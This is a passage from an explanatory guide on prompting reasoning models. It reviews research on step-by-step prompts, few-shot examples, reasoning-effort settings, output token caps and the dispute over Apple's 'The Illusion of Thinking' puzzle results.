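The set-up may explain much of this. Without the phrase, the prompt was only "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", which encourages an immediate answer, and the models often produced fewer than 30 tokens of working. The phrase came after "Answer:", so it began the model's own reply and started the reasoning that the bare prompt had suppressed. Ge and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, although DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition. On AIME problems,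 the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 "reflections" (passages beginning with words such as "Wait") per problem, which suggests it was stuck in a loop.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter version, whose prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead, fit this explanation. Without the phrase, it solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while the model four times its size solved three. Adding the phrase cut the smaller model's score to one. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen template can stop a reasoning model from reasoning, but weak evidence that the phrase helps a model running as its developer intended.

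The evidence that step-by-step reasoning can hurt performance is strongest for tasks that don't need a longer calculation. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on instruction-following benchmarks and found that step-by-step reasoning could make them worse at following instructions. The models' internal attention to the constraints in the prompt also fell, which may be the cause. Asking for more reasoning could therefore make a model less likely to give an answer in the exact format a user needs.

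*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) found a larger effect on questions with no determinate answer, where the correct response was to recognise that the question couldn't be settled. Models did so in 77.1% of trials when they had to answer directly, and less often with each prompt that asked for more deliberation, down to 62.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to its starting point of 83.7%. When a request is incomplete, like the helpline manager's, asking for more thought may therefore produce a confident number when the user needed to hear that a fact was missing. It is a separate question whether the wording does as much harm to a model that reasons regardless of the prompt.

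Training a model to reason may do similar harm, even without a special prompt. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) looked at logically valid arguments that people find unacceptable in ordinary conversation, and invalid ones that people accept. Reasoning models did much worse on these than on arguments where logic and everyday judgement agree. Chat models built from the same base model and prompted to reason step by step often did better.

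### Prescribing a method

A prescribed method could supply knowledge the model lacks, or it could replace a better method the model would have used. The model could also not follow the method, or follow it but make mistakes.

Models often ignore instructions about the form of their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 items that each paired a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as its language, its length or the use of capital letters. The models complied 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six ever wrote its reasoning in JSON (a structured data format) or entirely in capitals. In one example, the prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 using fewer than five words of reasoning. The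 model began by discussing the word limit, which already took too many words.

A model may treat an instruction about method, such as "solve this by induction", differently from one about format, such as "reason in capitals". But even when the visible answer uses the prescribed method's headings, the hidden reasoning may not have followed that method.

Models can also fail to execute a method correctly. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a study of how models carry out arithmetic procedures, cites work by Shojaee and colleagues in which models failed at puzzles even with the full solution procedure in the prompt. Follow-up work found that performance varied greatly with the task's design and complexity. These failures are consistent with Sprague and colleagues' finding that chat models struggled mainly with execution. When execution is the problem, a better plan is unlikely to help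 much, but a tool that runs code probably would.

OpenAI's advice reflects a worry that the user's method may displace a better one. Kwon and colleagues tested only the form of the reasoning, and "Solve this step by step" doesn't name a method. Testing the worry would mean giving a reasoning model the same problems with and without a method that a competent person had chosen. Until someone does that, the advice is a reasonable guess.

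### Asking for an explanation

There is also some evidence for asking models to show their reasoning. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The sentence raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, to about 56%. The cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents, partly because 58% of the answers contained an explanation that nobody had requested.

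Of the 38 models, 17 reasoned by default, 16 could reason but didn't at the settings Akimitsu used, and five had no reasoning mode. The average could hide a large difference between these groups. If the 17 gained nothing, the other 21 must have gained about 11 points on average, which is high but within the range of the Wharton results for chat models. A reasoning model might gain because writing out the argument exposes an error before it states its final answer, but we can't tell from the average whether that happens.

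Asking for an explanation didn't help models deal with distractions. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem, and accuracy fell by 12.3 points. The loss was about the same with or without the request for an explanation, and models that reasoned by default had no detectable protection.

An explanation also isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) scores a model's reasoning and the justification in its answer separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only reasoning available was a provider-generated summary, and earlier work had shown that such summaries can be unfaithful to the original. A reader can use an explanation to check whether the argument holds, which is often all they need, but finding out why the model gave the answer requires other evidence.

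### "Answer only" prompts

Evaluators often ask for only a letter or number because it is easy to grade. A chat model can reason only in its response, so this prevents it from working through the problem first. A reasoning model can still generate thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers. In the Wharton test, chat models told not to explain or think scored up to 13.5 points lower than when they were asked to reason step by step, while o3-mini and o4-mini scored only about 3 points lower.

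Suppose a chat model scores 40% when it has to reply with a single letter and 52% when it can work through the problem first. A reasoning model scores 70% and 72% under the same two prompts, so it leads by 30 points under the first and 20 under the second. The 30-point lead is the correct figure for an application that accepts only a letter. But it overstates the difference in what the two models can do, because only the reasoning model worked through the problem before answering.

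Telling a reasoning model to "answer directly" may still shorten its hidden reasoning. The reasoning models in the Wharton test answered faster with that prompt, but the time saved could have come from shorter reasoning, a shorter visible answer or both. An evaluator can check by comparing reasoning token counts with and without the prompt. The effort setting limits reasoning more directly than a sentence in the prompt does.

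A required output format can unintentionally have the same effect as an "answer only" prompt. If a JSON template has only an answer field, a chat model has to answer immediately. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which tested models on abstract puzzles, added a reasoning field to the template for chat models and otherwise used the same prompt as for reasoning models. The reasoning field should come before the answer field, or the model will give its answer before working through the problem.

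Giving a chat model room to reason doesn't make it perform like a reasoning model. The chat models in that test still scored far lower, though some also had trouble producing valid JSON. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) found that several prompting techniques made little difference to GPT-4o's performance, and that o1-preview outperformed it almost throughout.

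### A rule for users and a rule for evaluators

Users should leave out "think step by step" if the model generates reasoning tokens at their chosen setting. They can still ask for an explanation if someone will read it, and name a method if the method matters. If the model doesn't generate reasoning tokens, they should ask it to work through any question that involves calculation or logic before answering.

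Evaluators should let every model reason before it answers, even if this requires different prompts for different models. For example, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* gave the reasoning models a plain prompt and ran the chat models both with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. If users will ask for answers without reasoning, evaluators should also test that condition and report its score separately.

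## Whether to include worked examples

Putting worked examples in the prompt, or few-shot prompting, was the other standard way to get better answers from a chat model. Reasoning models gain much less from it, and on hard problems examples have often lowered their scores. An example is still a good way to show a model a format or convention that is hard to describe. The first systematic test, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), came two months after the release of o1-preview. It tested the new model with a set of prompting methods that had worked very well for GPT-4.

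### What Medprompt did for GPT-4

Nori and other researchers, mostly at Microsoft, published Medprompt in 2023 to test how much prompting alone could improve GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. Medprompt converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches a bank of answered questions for those with the closest embeddings and uses them as worked examples.

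Each example includes a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The researchers discarded any example whose reasoning led to the wrong answer. GPT-4's explanations were more detailed than those of human experts and worked better as examples.

Medprompt then runs the same question through the model several times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. Language models are slightly more likely to choose options in certain positions, and shuffling stops that bias from favouring the same answer in every run.

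On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain question. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%. o1-preview scored 96.0% with no examples and no voting, and cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

The MedQA questions were public, so o1-preview's training data might have included them. To check, Nori and colleagues built a new test from 275 questions in Japan's February 2024 licensing exam, which took place after the training data ended. They left the questions in Japanese. o1-preview scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. On the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU, however, o1-preview scored lower, with 93.6% against 95.8%.

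### The same methods on o1-preview

For anyone writing prompts, the more useful part of the study is its separate test of each method on o1-preview. Because OpenAI had fixed the model's temperature at 1, Nori and colleagues ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

Putting five examples in the prompt significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. On the other benchmarks the effect was mixed, and on average it was negative. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. Their template introduced multiple-choice questions "with answers" and left room only for a letter, so the examples probably contained no reasoning. If so, the result doesn't show how o1-preview would have responded to Medprompt's own examples, which included reasoning.

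A prompt tailored to the task helped slightly. It described the questions as a test of clinical reasoning for a licensing exam and listed the subjects they covered. But it also included the instruction to "think deeply and thoroughly", so that instruction, rather than the description, may have caused the small gain.

Voting over shuffled answers was the only part of Medprompt that helped on every benchmark, but it was expensive. Nori and colleagues estimated that running all of MedQA cost about $5 for GPT-4o with a few examples (88% correct), $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%) and $500 for o1-preview with five votes per question (96%). The last is about 39 cents per question. o1-preview's score from single answers also rounds to 96%, so voting can't have helped it much on MedQA. The section on token budgets covers the return on repeated attempts with current models.

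Nori and colleagues also tried to change how long o1-preview reasoned by varying only the wording of the prompt. In their "quick response" prompt, the user is in an emergency and speed matters more than careful analysis. In the "extended reasoning" prompt, the user is in no hurry, wants the model to spend as long as it needs, and will be "very sad" if it answers quickly and gets the question wrong. Both prompts asked for only the answer. The model produced significantly more reasoning tokens with the extended prompt, and accuracy tended to rise with the number of tokens.

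This is consistent with the evidence against "think step by step". That phrase asks a reasoning model to do what it already does, while the extended prompt asks it to do more, and o1-preview had no effort setting that could achieve the same thing. The comparison was also between the extended prompt and one that rushed the model. Some of the difference may come from rushing making the answers worse, which wouldn't happen with a plain question.

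The study has other limits, and Nori and colleagues called it preliminary. It covered only multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them medical, and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. o1-preview also scored 96% on MedQA, missing only about 51 questions, and Google researchers had found that some questions in the set had wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording. A change in method could therefore raise the score by a few points at most, but could lower it by much more.

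### Examples that lowered scores on harder problems

DeepSeek reported the same problem two months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model R1, lists sensitivity to prompts as a limitation and states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", but gives no figures there. DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format in words.

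DeepSeek's paper also offers a possible explanation, though it is about training rather than prompts. Solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to do, so a model that imitates them may skip those steps too.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether poor examples were the problem by giving better ones to five open reasoning models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. The examples came from a collection of 114,000 problems with R1's full reasoning, including its checks and changes of direction. For each test question, they retrieved the most closely related problems. Two of the five models had learned to reason from R1's output, so the examples matched the style of their training.

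The examples lowered every model's accuracy on both tests. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by as much as 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by 1 to 5% with one example and by 4 to 8% with three.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations. A model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy steps from it, or it may fail to see which part of the method carries over. One question was about choosing seats from a row of 16 so that no three consecutive seats are chosen. The retrieved example had a rule about neighbouring pairs and listed every pair. The model should have listed the seats in the same way and then applied the new rule. Instead, it assumed that no two chosen seats could be adjacent, which is a much stricter condition.

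Their main example of copying is less convincing. The question was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. An example about splitting the same digits into two groups led the model to the idea that each should add up to about 18, and it concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. Wang and colleagues treat this as a mistake. The model may have copied the step without a reason, but the conclusion is true of every such number. The digits total 36, divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible difference is zero.

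Wang and colleagues also found a way to make the examples useful. The model compares the example with the new question, notes which techniques should carry over, and then solves the question from its notes without seeing the example's reasoning. With some rounds of self-revision, this raised the AIME 2025 score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output from 42.0% to 51.3%. But the method calls the model many times for each question. Taking the most common of 32 answers, with no examples, needed a roughly comparable number of calls and scored 52.0%, so the extra computation may have mattered more than the examples, at least on this test.

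### Studies in which examples helped

Ge and colleagues, who got unusually good results from "Let's think step by step", also found large benefits from worked examples. They added five short solutions in a human style to the prompt, such as a few lines on how many trees workers had planted in a grove, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH rose from 42.3% to 79.0%.

A single example worked best for most of the models on AIME 2024. With no examples, the 32-billion-parameter model solved three of the 30 problems. It solved 17 with one example, 12 with two, nine with three, and 13 with either four or five. These results vary too irregularly to establish that one example is ideal, but the model did much better with any of these numbers of examples than with none.

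The weakness of this evidence is again the low baseline. Ge and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems with no examples and 23.3% with the best number of them. The same model scored 42.0% with no examples when Wang and colleagues ran it on the 2025 exam. The two exams had different problems, but a gap that large probably comes from Ge and colleagues' set-up, which often led the model to answer immediately or loop endlessly. Examples fixed both faults by showing that the answer should contain some working and then stop. For the 32-billion-parameter model, five examples cut the average number of "reflections" per AIME problem from 414 to fewer than three.

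Their 8-billion-parameter model is a useful check because it had a different template and started from a much better score. Five examples lowered its accuracy on four of the six tests. It fell from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME and from 78.2% to 69.1% on GSM8K.

Many more examples may work differently. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 16 to 128 worked solutions in the prompt. On mathematics, R1 and other reasoning models generally improved with more examples, while Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, got worse. Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, went from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems and used 24% fewer reasoning tokens. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's statement about R1, but Chung and colleagues compared large numbers of examples with each other. A model can improve between 16 and 128 examples and still do no better than with none.

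### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Examples | Accuracy compared with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | o1-preview | five medical questions, probably with answers only | lower on MedQA, mixed elsewhere |
| Wang and colleagues | five open models, up to 32 billion parameters | one to three closely matched problems with R1's full reasoning | lower for every model |
| Ge and colleagues | DeepSeek's distilled models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | one to five short solutions | mostly higher, but mostly lower for the 8-billion model |
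| Chung and colleagues | R1, GPT-5.2 and smaller open models | 16 to 128 solutions | rises with number for most reasoning models, with no comparison to zero |

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Ge et al. and Wang et al. both tested the distilled models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Scores rose at both sizes in one study and fell at both in the other.

The length of the reasoning in the examples may matter because models imitate it. When Ge and colleagues included examples in their tests on MATH, correct answers clustered around 100 tokens of working, which is enough for an easy problem but far too little for a hard one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the same effect in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat or reasoning models. Longer solutions in the examples generally raised scores on a set of 500 competition problems.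 On harder problems, examples could keep the model's reasoning too short, so the developers used none. But short examples can't be the whole problem, because Wang and colleagues' long examples also did harm.

The similarity of the examples better explains that result. Chung and colleagues compared examples drawn from the problems most similar to each question with examples drawn from the least similar. The similar examples worked better for sorting bank customers' queries by topic, since queries that sound alike usually belong to the same topic. They did worse for geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, probably because problems that sound alike can need different methods. Retrieving the most similar examples, one of Medprompt's strengths, may therefore be a poor choice for a reasoning model with a hard problem.

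The largest factor, though, is probably how well the model does without examples. Examples help when something in the prompt or settings has stopped the model from reasoning properly, but it is better to fix that problem directly. When a reasoning model can work normally, there is little good evidence that a few examples make it better at solving problems.

### Teaching a method and showing a format

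A worked example shows both how to reach an answer and what the answer should look like. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) cites work by Min and colleagues in which randomly changing the answers in the examples did little harm to performance on several classification tasks. The models seemed to be learning mainly what the inputs and outputs looked like.

Chung and colleagues ran a similar check on reasoning models. They kept every question and final answer in the examples but replaced all the reasoning with the first example's reasoning, which was irrelevant to the other problems. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's geometry score by 9.4 points with the correct reasoning and 8.1 points with the irrelevant reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 6.9 and 3.6 points.

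Chung and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples. Their results partly support this, but the smaller model kept most of its gain, and the larger one kept half, when the examples contained no relevant procedure. With 128 examples, the difference between correct and irrelevant reasoning was six problems out of 479 for one model and twelve for the other. Some of the gain that remained without a relevant procedure probably came from learning the answer format, since the grader required an exact match and the examples showed 128 correctly written answers.

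Tests on newer models fit this distinction between method and format:

- *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would perform better. Three worked examples changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. Raising the effort from low to high with no examples added 3.5 points, several times as much as any change from the examples.
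- *TextReasoningBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 four examples for sorting texts into categories, along with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose by about 1% for film reviews and 1.6% for news topics, but by nearly 4% on a test of sarcasm. People disagree about what counts as sarcastic, so examples can show where the people who labelled the test drew the line.
- *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra and two other recent models on patterns of fruit names that followed the layout of a hidden graph. The models had to work out the rule from the prompt. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 examples, and its scores were much lower without them. Reasoning was switched off for this model and the reply was limited to 16 tokens, so the result applies to a reasoning model used like a chat model.

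In the last two cases, the examples contained information that the instructions didn't. A model can't work out by reasoning alone how a particular group of people labelled sarcasm. Examples like these give the model facts about the task, whereas a worked algebra solution shows it a method it probably already has.

### Benchmarks with five examples in the standard prompt

Many older benchmarks have a standard prompt with five worked examples. This made sense for base models, which continue a text and so may not answer a bare question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that some recent base models still do substantially worse without examples. For a finished reasoning model, the same prompt may have no effect or lower the score.

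Suppose that adding the standard five examples to a prompt raises a chat model's score from 60% to 66% and lowers a reasoning model's from 82% to 78%. The reasoning model leads by 22 points with no examples, by 12 with the standard prompt, and by 16 if each model gets the prompt that suits it. An evaluator needs the standard prompt to compare the new score with published ones, but should use the best prompt for each model to find out what the models can do, because the standard one understates the reasoning model's performance by four points. An evaluator who needs both scores has to run the benchmark twice and should state which score is which.

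The choice and order of the examples also affect the result. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same 16 geometry examples in different orders. It scored 76.0% with the original order, 81.2% when each example led smoothly to the next, and 72.7% when the examples changed direction abruptly. A benchmark that always uses one order doesn't measure this variation, and the order that suited an older model may not suit a newer one.

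Deleting the examples can cause a different problem, because they may have been the only part of the prompt that showed the model it should reply with a single letter. Without them, a model might write "The correct diagnosis is pericarditis", and a program looking for "C" would mark it wrong. The score may then fall for reasons unrelated to the model's medical knowledge. An evaluator who removes examples should therefore state the format in words, as DeepSeek recommends, and read some of the replies that the grader rejected.

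### Deciding for a particular task

A sensible way to start is to describe the output in words, without examples, and see what goes wrong. Suppose the helpline manager wants a model to sort volunteers' notes into housing, benefits, family and other. The model reads the notes correctly but files a call from a tenant facing eviction under benefits, because the trouble began when a payment stopped. The charity classifies calls by what the caller stands to lose, so it would file this one under housing.

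Here the manager should first try adding the rule to the prompt. If the charity's habits are too numerous or too vague to write down, two or three examples of disputed cases would probably work better. Each should show the note and the correct category, without reasoning. The examples shouldn't all have the same category, in case the model takes that as part of the pattern. If the failures are wrong calculations or poor judgement, more reasoning effort or adding a missing fact is probably a better remedy than examples.

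The manager then needs to check whether the examples helped, using notes that played no part in writing the prompt. Suppose the manager runs 200 such notes through the prompt with and without examples, at the same effort setting. The examples correct 14 mistakes and introduce six, for a gain of four percentage points. If the examples made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to six would still occur about one time in nine. Because this evidence is weak, the manager should test more notes before relying on it, and it also helps to run each version several times.

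For harder tasks, the number of reasoning tokens is also worth comparing. If adding the examples sharply reduces the count and also lowers accuracy, the model is probably imitating the length of the worked solutions. Keeping only the final answers in the examples may then preserve the format without shortening the reasoning.

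## Setting reasoning effort and leaving room for the answer

A prompt's wording and examples only indirectly affect how long a model reasons. The effort setting and the output cap affect it more directly, and a cap that is too low for the effort setting can leave the user without an answer.

### What the effort levels mean

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents, distinguishes controls that set an upper limit on reasoning tokens, such as 4,096, from those that set an effort level, a word such as "low" or "high" with no fixed number of tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer effort levels, though Google calls the setting "thinking level".

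Anthropic's guide *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model determines for each request whether to reason at all, and at medium effort it might skip reasoning for a simple query.

Anthropic's current models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At lower levels, models also make fewer and terser tool calls. In long tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early. A low setting can therefore lower a model's score even on a task that needs little reasoning. Effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so lowering it isn't a good way to shorten them.

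OpenAI has the same five levels plus "none" and "minimal", and each model supports only some of the seven. Its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work for each answer, all billed at the usual price per token. Mode and effort are set independently, so "high" in standard mode and "high" in pro mode are different test conditions.

The defaults differ too:

| Model | Default effort | Can the developer turn reasoning off? |
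|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | partly, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | no |

An evaluator who doesn't specify the effort level can therefore change the test without noticing. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so the same request runs one level lower on the newer model. Even for a single model, the default can depend on the product. Claude Opus 4.7 defaults to high through the API, but Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives xhigh as the default in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A test at the API default would understate how well the model performs for Claude Code users.

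Setting the level explicitly doesn't make two models comparable either. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. A service between the user and the model can also change the level. Vercel notes that "max" can become "xhigh" on some routes through its AI Gateway, which forwards requests to models from many developers. A comparison of two models at "high" should therefore include how many tokens each used.

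Higher effort usually improves accuracy somewhat, as it did for GPT-5 in the test on comparing research ideas, but with diminishing returns. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at high effort, which already provides most of the gain, and reports that max often adds only a little over xhigh and costs more. Anthropic gives no accuracy or cost figures with this advice, so users have to measure the trade-off on their own tasks.

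### When the reasoning uses up the cap

When a call reaches the output cap, OpenAI's API returns the status "incomplete" and gives the cap as the reason. The reasoning counts towards the cap and comes first, so this can happen before the model produces any visible text. The user still pays for the call. Test software that reads only the reply's text then receives an empty string, which an automatic grader will mark as wrong.

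Lowering the effort makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the model used its entire 100-token limit on reasoning with effort set to "none". When the user removed the limit, the model used no reasoning tokens. This is one user's bug report, but the token counts are easy to check.

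A low token cap can end a completion before the model gives its answer. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested whether Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, gave better answers when his software added relevant extracts from a knowledge base to the prompt. He ran 117 questions with and without the extracts, producing 234 completions. He set the cap at 1,536 tokens, noting that the model returned empty text below that level. Even at that cap, 42 completions (18%) ended during the reasoning and contained no answer.

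These failures affected 28 of the 117 questions. O'Hare reran both versions of each affected question with a cap of 4,096. Three questions still had no answer in one of the versions, so he dropped them. His final comparison combined 25 pairs of answers from the higher cap with 89 from the lower one. Both answers in a pair had the same cap, which kept the comparison fair, but the overall averages don't measure the model's performance at either cap.

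The low cap did more harm in a follow-up on 57 of the questions, in which O'Hare replaced the extracts with shuffled, masked or irrelevant ones to see what made them useful. At 1,536 tokens, between 35.7% and 50.0% of the completions in each condition were empty, and only one of nine comparisons remained statistically significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons. He repeated the experiment with a cap of 4,096 and one retry at 8,192, which reduced the share of empty completions to between 1.8% and 5.4%. Six of eleven comparisons then remained significant, and they showed that any well-formed extract from the knowledge base was better than none, a result the low cap had probably hidden.

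If a share e of replies is empty and the model gets a share a of the others right, the test reports

score = (1 − e) × a

With 18% of replies empty and 80% of the rest correct, the measured score is 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6%. Dropping the empty replies would raise the score to 80%, which is probably too high because the model ran out of tokens on the questions it reasoned about longest, and those are likely to be harder than average. If it could answer half of them correctly with more room, its true score would be 65.6 + 9 = 74.6%. The evaluator can only find the true score by running those questions again with a higher token cap.

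A fixed cap can also reverse a comparison. Suppose raising the effort lifts the accuracy of finished answers from 80% to 85%, but also raises the share of empty replies from 5% to 20%. The reported score falls from 76% to 68%, and more reasoning appears to have made the model worse. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In another part of his study, O'Hare gave ten models a cap of 2,048 tokens. GLM-4.6 hit the cap 174 times, and he warns against treating the results as a clean ranking of ability.

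### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some tasks have correct answers that exceed the token cap even if the model doesn't reason. This was one of the main objections to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They tested reasoning models on gradually larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. A solution counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could generate up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at every size.

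Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually collapsed to near zero. The models used more reasoning tokens at first, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, although they were mostly well below the limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from this, and from the failures with the full solution procedure mentioned earlier, that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

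One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another. Only one disc can move at a time, and no disc can sit on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore twice the minimum for n − 1 discs, plus one, which equals 2ⁿ − 1.

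Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that each move takes about ten tokens to list. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, or roughly 328,000 tokens, about five times the limit. Even at two tokens per move, the list wouldn't fit. The last column of the table, which is not from Lawsen, gives the chance of a perfect list for a solver that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves.

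| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? | Chance of no mistake at 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | yes | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | yes | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | yes | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no | under 0.01% |

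Lawsen also cited a replication in which a model cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for this puzzle are also very common, so a model could reproduce one from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves, rather than write a program to do it.

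His other main objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle. Several actors, each with an agent, have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

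In response to both objections, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove towers of more than 12 discs and river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models were already failing on smaller puzzles.

The arithmetic supports them on that point. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and the full list of moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. The prompt told models to include a complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning, so a model that followed this instruction could write the list several times. But 64,000 tokens is enough for about 25 copies of the list for eight discs, or about six for ten. The models also went wrong early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within about the first 100 of roughly 1,000 moves with about ten.

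Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that models inaccurately estimate how much they can write and stop too soon. That could explain some incomplete lists, but not an error at move 40.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by removing the need for a long reply. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then asked again from the resulting position until the model finished or made a mistake. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten discs. The model still began to fail at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to have trouble at four discs. The pair usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

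Their results for the river crossing were quite different. When they used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That task is easier than its size suggests, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. No such routine exists for four or five pairs with a boat for three, and those versions took the most tokens and had the lowest success rates. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only about four valid moves, so at least part of that early failure was specific to the model.

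The original result had several causes. The output limit accounts for the failures above 12 discs, and the models failed the largest river crossings because those puzzles had no solution. The failures at eight to ten discs were real mistakes in carrying out a long, exact procedure, but they don't show that ability suddenly disappears at that size. One mistake spoils the whole solution, so a constant error rate of 1% per move produces a collapse between seven and nine discs, as the last column of the table shows.

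A constant error rate can't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12, and the models reasoned less as the puzzles became too hard. Random sampling of tokens wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% with normal sampling. All these experiments used models from 2025, so they don't establish how many discs a current model can manage.

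### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Shojaee and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, models with reasoning switched off did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which such extra reasoning makes answers worse.

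The researchers tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba under two conditions. In the controlled condition, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using the effort setting for OpenAI's models and a token limit in the prompt for the others, along with phrases such as "think harder". In the natural condition, they left the amount of reasoning unspecified, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

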